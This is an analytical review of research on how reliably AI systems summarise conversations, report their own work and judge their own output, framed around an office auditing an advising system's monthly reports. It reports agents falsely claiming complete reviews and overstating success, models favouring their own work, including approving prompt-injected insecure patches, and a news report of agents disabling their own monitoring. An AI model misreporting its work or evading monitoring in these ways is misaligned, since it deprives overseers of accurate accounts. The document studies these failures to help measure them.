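The largest recent comparison is *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 models summarised 1,800 conversations, including 300 meetings and 300 medical consultations. A further model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, proposed the key facts for each conversation and then reviewed its own list. The researchers decided on any fact where the review differed from the original list. Another model matched the facts to the summaries and checked the summaries' claims. These are the scores for five of the 28 models, in per cent.

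| Model | Meetings: completeness | Meetings: faithfulness | Healthcare: completeness | Healthcare: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.7 | 98.2 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 97.6 | 73.7 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.2 | 97.9 | 71.8 | 96.2 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 19.2 | 96.9 | 50.7 | 94.1 |

On meetings, the five models' faithfulness scores are within 1.3 points of each other, but completeness ranges from about a fifth to four-fifths, so a buyer who saw only the faithfulness scores would wrongly think the models were interchangeable.

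Models that reasoned at length before answering omitted less but were no more faithful. With reasoning switched on, the completeness of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, rose from 59.8 to 68.9 per cent across all settings, while its faithfulness fell from 95.3 to 93.9 per cent.

Some of the low completeness scores reflect the instructions. The models were told only to "Summarize the above conversation", without a specified length or reader, and a model that writes three sentences by default will miss most of a long meeting. An office can ask for a fuller summary. The faithfulness scores are also less exact than their decimals suggest. When Zhou and colleagues compared the checking model with human judgements, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims, was 87 per cent.

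A long text can contain errors even when its faithfulness score is high. At a score of 96.5 per cent, a medical note with 40 claims contains 1.4 unsupported claims on average.

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 114 meetings for Cisco's Webex. The best mean accuracy was 0.583, and the models did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.1 scored clearly higher than the others on completeness, at 0.886. They scored the summaries against a structured reference that other models had built from the transcript, so a true statement could lose marks if the reference lacked it. The low accuracy therefore does not mean that two-fifths of the claims were invented.

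The results for written documents are similarly mixed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* reports that ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, averaged about 80 per cent completeness on Arabic articles. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) catalogues the factual errors in abstracts that five models wrote for the paper itself, which none could have seen in training.

### Finding what is missing

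Readers can look up a claim they doubt, but nothing in the account shows them that an objection was left out. Summaries may also be especially likely to omit objections. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants said whether they thought their own view was a minority one, and every model tested wrote summaries that represented the minority opinions less well than the rest. In the example office, refusals make up a tenth of the responses, and each objection makes up an even smaller share.

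Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to detect omissions by altering the source. They take one fact, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", and change it to "nearly two thirds". A language model then calculates how probable the unchanged summary is, given each version of the source. With *S* for the summary, *X* for the source, *X*′ for the altered source and ℓ for the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the score is

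Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

If the summary mentions the fact, altering the source should make the summary less probable, so Δ is large. If the summary omits it, Δ should be close to zero. Averaging over several alterations makes the result steadier.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without. Given a random summary that omits its fact and a random one that includes it, the method ranked them correctly 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 64 per cent for the best rival method. However, the score also changed when they only reworded the fact, and correcting for this lowered the figure to between 59 and 62 per cent. Somebody also has to choose which fact to test, so the method adds little for a manager who already knows to ask about the repealed rule.

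Asking a strong model to check the summary can work better. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at spotting dialogue turns that a summary had missed and views it had distorted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was moderate to poor at both, and an older Llama model was worse.

### Reviews with unread files

AI agents also write reports of their own work. These reports are closer to the example office than meeting summaries are, because the writer is describing its own actions rather than what other people said. Three studies from 2026 compare such reports with logs of what the agents did.

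In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, including auditing the security of a billing service and checking 240 mathematical proofs. Each folder held between 100 and 519 files. For the eight proprietary models, the researchers confirmed that each folder would fit in the model's context window. They added no obstacles and prompted the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

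A program then checked each agent's log and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent. For those runs, a judge model compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. The report disclosed the gap in 152 runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, and the misleading share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

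Some of the claims were blatantly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files and wrote that it had read them all in full. Other claims were misleading but would pass a check of faithfulness. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not involve reading it.

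The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that reported an incomplete review missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either forbade the agents to delegate or made them hand parts of the job to subagents. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 per cent, but the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so delegation helped users overall.

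These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tuned the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Five jobs is also a small sample. The 67.9 per cent comes from the logs, but the 80.4 depends on the judge model. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict eight times out of eight on 91 per cent of the incomplete runs, but its verdicts were not necessarily right.

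### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports on everyday work. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which software developers used coding agents on their own projects. They took at most one report from each session, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and three or more in 57 of those.

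The true share in this sample could be higher, because Yang and colleagues did not count claims they could not settle from the logs as unfaithful. It could also differ elsewhere, because the developers had all chosen to log and publish their sessions, and companies with private code may use agents differently.

Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims to study what kinds of false claim agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded or corrected it. Agents had overstated their success in 235 of the claims (69.3 per cent). In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place and the user's request was still unfulfilled.

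Misreported observations, such as wrong counts or test results, made up 13 per cent of the disputed claims. One agent wrote that a list of pending tasks had grown from six to 14, when it had added four and the total was ten. In a monthly report full of totals, this kind of mistake matters most. It may also be undercounted, because a user soon notices that a feature doesn't work but might never recount a list.

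Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded activity. That is little effort, but somebody has to notice the error first.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection, so their study is not fully independent of Yang and colleagues'. They asked how much of an agent's work its final message mentions. They matched each claim to at most one action in the log and calculated

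omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches) ÷ (all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, the reports left out an average of 90.6 per cent of the agent's actions and mentioned about one in eleven. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report does not indicate that the work went badly.

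The figure overstates the problem. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, even a candid report of that length had to leave at least 55 actions, or 93 per cent, unmatched. The claim "I updated the settings files" matches one action even if the agent changed six files. Most of the missing actions were presumably not worth reporting. The office's nine missing objections are different because the evaluator first decided what was worth reporting.

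In a second test, which avoids the one-to-one matching, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.202 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect reconstruction). Someone who read only the report would therefore learn little about how the agent had worked.

The study also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute". LCS(*R*, *P*) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both *R* and *P* in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. They defined

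repair = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It then reads the file, changes it, reads it again and changes it again, but never runs the tests. It reports that it changed the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, in that order, but only one is in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report matches the plan better than it matches the work.

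Across 2,327 sessions, the median lean towards the plan was zero, so reports did not generally lean that way. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the reports leaned towards it, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result.

But part of that correlation is built into the formula. Repair can be above zero only when the agent has departed from the plan, because a log that contains the whole plan in order also contains every series of steps that the report shares with the plan. Swapping reports between sessions at random would show how much correlation the formula produces by itself. Until someone does this, the leaning towards the plan is plausible but not firmly established.

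### Automatic checks of work reports

Comparing every report with its log by hand is impractical, so both studies of SWE-chat tried using a model. This worked much better in one study than in the other.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67 per cent of them, and the human coder accepted 36 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore drew no conclusions from the share of unsupported claims, 35.3 per cent, which depended on the model's verdicts. This share cannot be compared with Yang and colleagues' similar figure of 37.24 per cent, which counts reports rather than claims.

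Yang and colleagues did better with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Their program, FaithDetector, takes a report and the log of the work that preceded it, looks for the kinds of error found in the disputed claims, and cites evidence for each verdict. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
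|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the false claim, and the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked that the file existed afterwards, although such installations normally create it.

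Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores. An office that wants to use such a checker would do well to judge about a hundred claims by hand first, as the other study did.

A checker of this kind also misses faults in the log. It would pass a report that gives the example office's false total of 760 acceptances, because that total matches the log. It would also pass the report that omits nine objections, because every claim in that report is true.

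### AI-written clinical notes

The best evidence on machine-written records in daily professional use comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the notes for patients' files. If a scribe also suggests diagnoses or billing codes, it both advises the doctor and writes the record of the visit in which the doctor took or ignored that advice.

*Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post by the medical-records software seller Praxis EMR, reports the results of a 2026 study in *JMIR Medical Informatics*. In a 2024 pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them in detail. They found accidental omissions in 18 per cent of the assessed notes, hallucinations (invented details) in 11.5 per cent, and material that should not have been there in 9.3 per cent. Omissions were the most common error even though they are the hardest to notice, and a busy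 doctor checking a note from memory will have missed some.

A more controlled comparison appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April. According to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026), Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues used five standardised primary care cases from the US veterans' health service. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases and that the AI notes were weaker on accuracy and thoroughness, among other things. The study used only five cases, and the clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary practice.

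Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, told The Hospitalist that AI scribes fill gaps with plausible language, "which can mask omissions". He added that they can document only what somebody says aloud. If a doctor notices a rash but does not mention it, the scribe cannot record it. Likewise, the note would not show that a doctor had rejected a suggested diagnosis if the doctor read it on the screen and moved on without comment.

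An overall omission rate does not distinguish harmless omissions from those that hide evidence against the product's advice. Suppose the product suggests a sinus infection and the patient mentions a stiff neck, which points to something more serious. If the note leaves out the stiff neck, it loses the main evidence against the suggestion. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to separately count omitted details that contradict the product's advice.

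### The account that nobody has scored

The studies of agents measure how accurately a system describes its own work, and the others measure the accuracy of summaries of documents, meetings and consultations. None measures the accuracy of an account of how people responded to a system's advice, so there is no measured error rate for the example office's monthly report.

The totals in such a report should be more reliable than an agent's account of a long coding session, because an ordinary program can count 700 acceptances, 200 edits and 100 refusals without a language model. The reasons for refusals are more like the opinions and meetings that models summarise incompletely. The measured results for those summaries are grounds for worry, but they don't provide a figure the office can plan with, because reporting on 100 short reasons is a much smaller job than summarising a two-hour meeting.

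The office could measure this itself. Before the system writes its report, an employee reads the reasons for all 100 refusals and lists the objections. Somebody then checks which objections the report mentions. The employee reads the reasons first because someone who has already read a fluent report that mentions only the length of the drafts may go looking for complaints about length.

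## Whether the errors favour the system

The example office's manager needs to know whether the errors in the record favour the system, as well as how common they are, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out over the year.

### Signed error

To measure direction, an auditor needs the actual acceptance rate for several months, for example from the letters the office sent. Over *n* months,

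signed error = (1/*n*) × Σ (reported acceptance rate − actual acceptance rate)

A positive value means the record makes the advice look better than it was. In the month when caseworkers accepted 60 drafts and corrected them elsewhere, the error is 76 − 70 = +6 percentage points. In the month when 60 refusals left no entry, it is +4.5 points. If a third month had an error of −1.5 points, the mean signed error over the three months would be +3 points.

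A second measure counts wrong entries instead of months:

self-favouring share = (errors that make the advice look better) ÷ (all errors)

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 entries from each of two logs and finds 80 wrong in each. In both cases, caseworkers actually accepted 700 recommendations.

| | Edits logged as acceptances | Acceptances logged as edits | Reported rate | Signed error | Self-favouring share |
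|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First log | 40 | 40 | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| Second log | 70 | 10 | 76% | +6 points | 87.5% |

An auditor who gave only the error rate, 8 per cent, would make the two logs look equally good.

The self-favouring share can differ from half even when a routine treats every entry alike. If a routine logs 5 per cent of 700 acceptances as edits, and 5 per cent of 300 edits and refusals as acceptances, it makes 35 errors of the first kind and 15 of the second. The self-favouring share is then 30 per cent, and the reported acceptance rate is 68 per cent instead of 70. When most responses are acceptances, random errors lower the reported rate because there are more acceptances to get wrong. Comparing the two error rates directly is safer. In the second log, 23 per cent of the edits and refusals (70 of 300) were logged as acceptances, while 1.4 per cent of the acceptances (10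 of 700) were logged as edits.

Small samples can also mislead. If each error were equally likely to favour the system or count against it, at least six of eight errors would favour it about one time in seven.

Nobody appears to have published either measure for a real response record. Coding agents do tend to overstate their success when they report on their own work, but the best figure for this comes from claims that users had disputed, and users rarely dispute a report that is too modest. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had given a user a false account of the state of a safeguard, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether such errors generally lean in one direction.

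### The same action, judged twice

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for it in what they count as ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although their list names eleven. The models rated pieces of work under three conditions:

- In the baseline, the work arrived in a new conversation, inside the user's message, and nothing in the conversation implied that the model had produced it.
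- In the same-turn condition, the model produced the work and rated it within one response.
- In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.

The clearest results concern code. The models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software problems, then rated how correct each patch was. Automatic tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be mistakes to catch.

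They summarised the ratings with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one working patch and one failing patch at random, with ratings *r*₁ and *r*₀. Then

AUROC = P(*r*₁ > *r*₀) + ½ P(*r*₁ = *r*₀)

AUROC is the probability that the working patch in a pair has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition (about eight pairs in 100) and 0.89 in the same-turn condition (about 11 in 100).

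The errors were systematic. In the ratings of GPT-5's patches, self-attribution raised the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones. This is the worst pattern for a manager, because bad work gets the most inflated ratings.

When a model rated another model's patches in the same conversational formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The formats alone do not explain the drop, because a prompt that made every judge more lenient would also have raised the ratings of other models' patches. So a developer who tests a self-checking system on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere will probably miss the bias, which will appear only once the system judges what it has just produced.

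In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure, a technique called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Khullar and colleagues report that reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, which means that 83 to 91 per cent of the reversals favoured the model.

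The bias depended mainly on where the work appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Baseline ratings usually differed by at most half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Larger reasoning budgets brought no consistent improvement.

It is unclear why this happens. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) points to anchoring, in which a model's first output shapes every later judgement in the same session. It therefore proposes reviewing work in a fresh session that contains only the work itself. Khullar and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

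In the example office, the bias would be most likely if the system wrote the monthly report in the same conversation where it gave the advice. If it opened a new session and read only the log, it would be closer to the baseline. A month of casework usually spans many conversations, so a new session is probably more common for monthly reports. But the system may well classify each response as "accepted" or "edited" directly after giving the advice, in which case the log entries are more exposed to the bias than the report is.

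The tasks in these experiments were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions or what happens when software condenses earlier messages. The newest models they tested came out in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on later ones.

### Preference for one's own text

Older research tests whether a model prefers its own text to someone else's. Because those texts differ, the preference may reflect real quality, whereas self-attribution bias concerns the same text presented in different ways. Both matter for the response record, because whoever classifies a caseworker's edit to a draft has to compare the system's wording with the caseworker's. A model that prefers its own wording may record the correction of an error as a matter of taste.

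In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) defined self-preference as a model rating its own output above texts that human readers consider equally good. They found it in the leading models of the time. The better a model could recognise its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text, which suggested that recognition might be the cause.

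Familiarity is a simpler explanation. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them. Perplexity is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is again the average log-probability per token. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a judge that rewards predictability will favour its own text without needing to recognise it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) similarly attributes models' ability to pick out their own programs to surface style rather than self-knowledge.

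Newer models still show the preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

*D* = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

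Rank 1 is best, so a positive *D* means that the author placed the answer higher than the others did. Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because *D* compares rankings of the same answer, writing good answers does not in itself raise a model's *D*.

The average slightly overstates how far a model moves its own answer, because the other seven judges also promote their own answers and so push the rest down. If every judge moves its own answer up by *b* places, the other seven answers fall by *b*/7 on average, and *D* is 8*b*/7. A *D* of 1.22 then means a promotion of about 1.07 places. Blinded doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is also uncertain whether the model that wrote an answer or the outside judges ranked it more accurately.

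Whether a model appears to favour itself can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A model that marks every answer severely can give its own answers low scores and still rank them near the top.

Models do not all favour their own summaries, the kind of text closest to a monthly report. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other evaluators did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. Both models are now old, but this difference is a reason to measure the direction of the bias separately for each system.

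### Models from the same family

An office might try to avoid self-preference by giving the log to a different model from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But each family's average includes models judging their own answers, so the figure does not isolate how a model ranks the work of another model in its family.

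*Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this overlap by using judges that never score their own outputs. It also cites earlier research that found same-family preference even when judges used a detailed list of criteria. For judges that handle images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports same-family preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. This result is suggestive at most, because nine or more pairings would favour the family about one time in 14 if each were equally likely to favour or disfavour it.

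*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a study by Dussert, in which models judged whether others had complied with requests and none favoured its own family. Models may be more likely to favour their own family when judging quality than when deciding whether something happened. If so, a sibling model would be safer for counting refusals than for judging whether they were justified.

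### Better answers and shared mistakes

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where correct answers are known. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the strongest Qwen model chose its own, it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

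When this model's answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. The two percentages are compatible, because a model that is usually right can be right in nearly all the cases where it prefers its own answer and still choose most of its few wrong answers. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency, which it did not do in the self-attribution experiments.

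The 86 per cent may have little to do with the answer being the model's own. A judge that cannot solve a problem may find any plausible wrong answer convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for an answer against the same competitor, the true self-preference is

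Δ = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3 per cent of its vote on average, but Δ was only 6.5 points, so most of the apparent self-preference remained when the answer came from elsewhere. For a small Qwen model, Δ was negative. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and attribute 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias was sometimes substantial. For Gemma 2 9B, Δ was 22.9 points on one set of questions.

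These findings weaken the idea that models favour their own work because it is theirs, but they do not make self-review safe, because a model can still miss its own mistakes. If the advising system believes that a repealed rule is still in force, it may log a caseworker's deletion of that rule as needless, and another model with the same outdated belief would do the same. Starting a fresh conversation helps against self-attribution bias, but it cannot supply the missing knowledge.

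### When only the label changes

Two groups of researchers have changed what a model is told about itself or about the work. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their real identity or a rival's. The models then rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots linked to one of the companies' models.

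The ratings favoured software that matched the assigned identity. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave security software built on GPT an average of 5.74 out of 7 and the same software built on Gemini 5.62. When they told it that it was Gemini, the averages were 5.60 and 5.88. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced this bias. The differences are small, but the experiment resembles the example office's situation, because an advising system's instructions often name the product it belongs to.

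Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had each of ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. When the selections were unlabelled, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the selections' quality, the judges' severity and two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

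Self-preference returned when the prompt said whose selection was being judged. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when attributed to another language model. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction, and the true source made no measurable difference. Compared with unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored work labelled as its own 0.28 points higher, whereas GPT-5.5 scored work labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower.

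This result is closer than it looks to the weak effect of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues found. The gap of 0.43 points is about 7 per cent of the distance from 1 to 7, and the half-point spread in the earlier study is 5 per cent of a ten-point range. The tasks may explain the remaining difference, since a story has no correct rating, while a security flaw is either present or absent. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered feasibility scores.

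Anthropic has run a similar check on transcripts labelled as Claude's. *Section 4b*, a summary of the company's alignment assessment, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured these transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Haiku 4.5 favoured them more, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Some later models may therefore be less susceptible to a label. But labels were never the main cause of self-attribution bias, so the check provides little evidence about bias towards work in the model's own earlier turns.

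### The label-swap test

None of these experiments asked a model to describe how people had responded to advice. A decisive test would have one model summarise each record in a set of real responses twice. The first prompt would present the responses as reactions to the model's own advice, and the second as reactions to another system's. Everything else, including the drafts, edits, refusals and reasons, would stay the same.

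For record *i*, let *R*ᵢ(own) and *R*ᵢ(other) be the acceptance rates in the two summaries. Then

label effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*R*ᵢ(own) − *R*ᵢ(other)]

The effect is the difference between the two signed errors. The actual acceptance rate is the same in both, so it cancels, and the researchers could calculate the effect without knowing that rate. They would still need the actual rate, and preferably a third summary without a label, to tell whether the model had favoured itself or been unfair to the other system.

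The acceptance rate is unlikely to show much if an ordinary program does the counting. The model has more freedom in choosing which objections to mention. Suppose caseworkers raised ten objections, and the summary mentions three under the "own" label and five under the "other" label. The omission rates are 70 and 50 per cent, a difference of 20 points in the system's favour. Researchers could make the same comparison for single entries by asking the model whether a change corrected an error or only altered the style.

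A fair test should vary more than the label. The position of work in the conversation mattered most in Khullar and colleagues' study, so half of the trials should place the advice in the model's own earlier turns and half in the user's message. The model should have written half of the advice, so that researchers can separate the effect of the label from familiarity with the text. They should also check the prompts for accidental clues. In an early version of *Style, Not Self*, the prompt listed authors in the same order as their programs, and most judges scored between 86 and 99 per cent from the order alone.

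Such a test would be affordable. If the difference in omission rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across records, about 95 records would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of five percentage points. The main expense would be paying people to list the objections beforehand.

Nobody appears to have published a label-swap test on summaries of human responses. Indirect evidence suggests that a system that classifies responses in the same conversation as its advice will probably make more self-favouring errors than one that reads the log afresh. A label alone will probably have a smaller effect, which may differ between models. The evidence provides no figure for either effect that an office could use to correct its reports.

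The errors could also count against the system. In the experiments, the model judged work with no human verdict attached, but a response record is full of human verdicts. *Cross-Context Review* notes that models trained on people's approval tend to agree with people, so a model that has just read 100 refusals might give them too much weight. The monthly report would then make the advice look worse than it was, which could lead a manager to drop a useful system.

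The example office could try the swap on its own records before trusting either guess. It would have the system write last month's report twice, exchanging the labels the second time, and repeat this for several months, because two reports from the same prompt also differ by chance.

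## Drift that the record cannot show

An office that has measured the error in its record can correct for it only while the error stays constant. Drift is a gradual change in the advice, in people's responses or in the way the system records them. When one system produces both the advice and the record, a single change can affect both, and the monthly figure may stay the same.

### How a fall in acceptance disappears

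Let *a* be the true acceptance rate, and let *k* be the share of non-acceptances (edits, refusals and silences) that the system logs as acceptances. Assume that it logs every real acceptance correctly. Then

recorded acceptance = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Suppose that in January the example office's caseworkers accept 700 of 1,000 recommendations and the system logs every response correctly, so *a* is 0.70 and *k* is 0. In June they accept only 600 of 1,000, but the system now logs a quarter of the other 400 as acceptances. The recorded rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. The manager sees 70 per cent in both months, although the number of recommendations that staff correct, refuse or ignore has risen by a third, from 300 to 400.

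Other combinations give the same figure. A record stays at *r* whenever *k* = (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*):

| True acceptance | Share of non-acceptances logged as acceptances | Recorded acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 65% | 14% | 70% |
| 60% | 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |

One number isn't enough to work out two unknowns, and a longer series doesn't help, because each month adds two more unknowns but only one more number.

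The two changes would cancel exactly only by coincidence or under some pressure in that direction. But partial cancellation can also hide the drift. If *k* rises only to 0.15, the recorded figure falls to 66 per cent, a four-point drop that could pass for ordinary variation between months.

### Checking 20 letters

It takes little outside evidence to expose the June figure. The log holds 700 acceptances, of which 100 are false. Somebody picks 20 of the 700 at random and compares each draft with the letter the office actually sent. The probability that all 20 are genuine is

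(600/700) × (599/699) × … × (581/681) ≈ 0.044

The check therefore finds at least one false acceptance with a probability of about 95 per cent, for perhaps an afternoon's work.

A sample of 20 can show that some entries are false, but it is too small to show how many. It would contain about three false entries on average, yet even if it contained none, one in seven acceptances in the log could still be false. If only 14 of the 700 were false, the checker would need to compare about 135 letters to have the same chance of finding at least one. To estimate the false share to within about four percentage points, the checker would need about 200.

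A single false entry doesn't prove drift, since the January log may have contained some too. The office needs samples from different months, chosen by someone other than the advising system. Because the checker starts from recorded acceptances, these samples cannot reveal responses that left no entry. Finding those would take a full comparison of two records.

### Updates that change the advice and the record

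The simplest cause of drift is a new model version. If the same model drafts the letters and classifies the responses, an update can make the drafts worse and the classification more generous on the same day. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrained its Composer model on users' responses and shipped a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post. At that pace, one monthly report would cover more than 140 versions.

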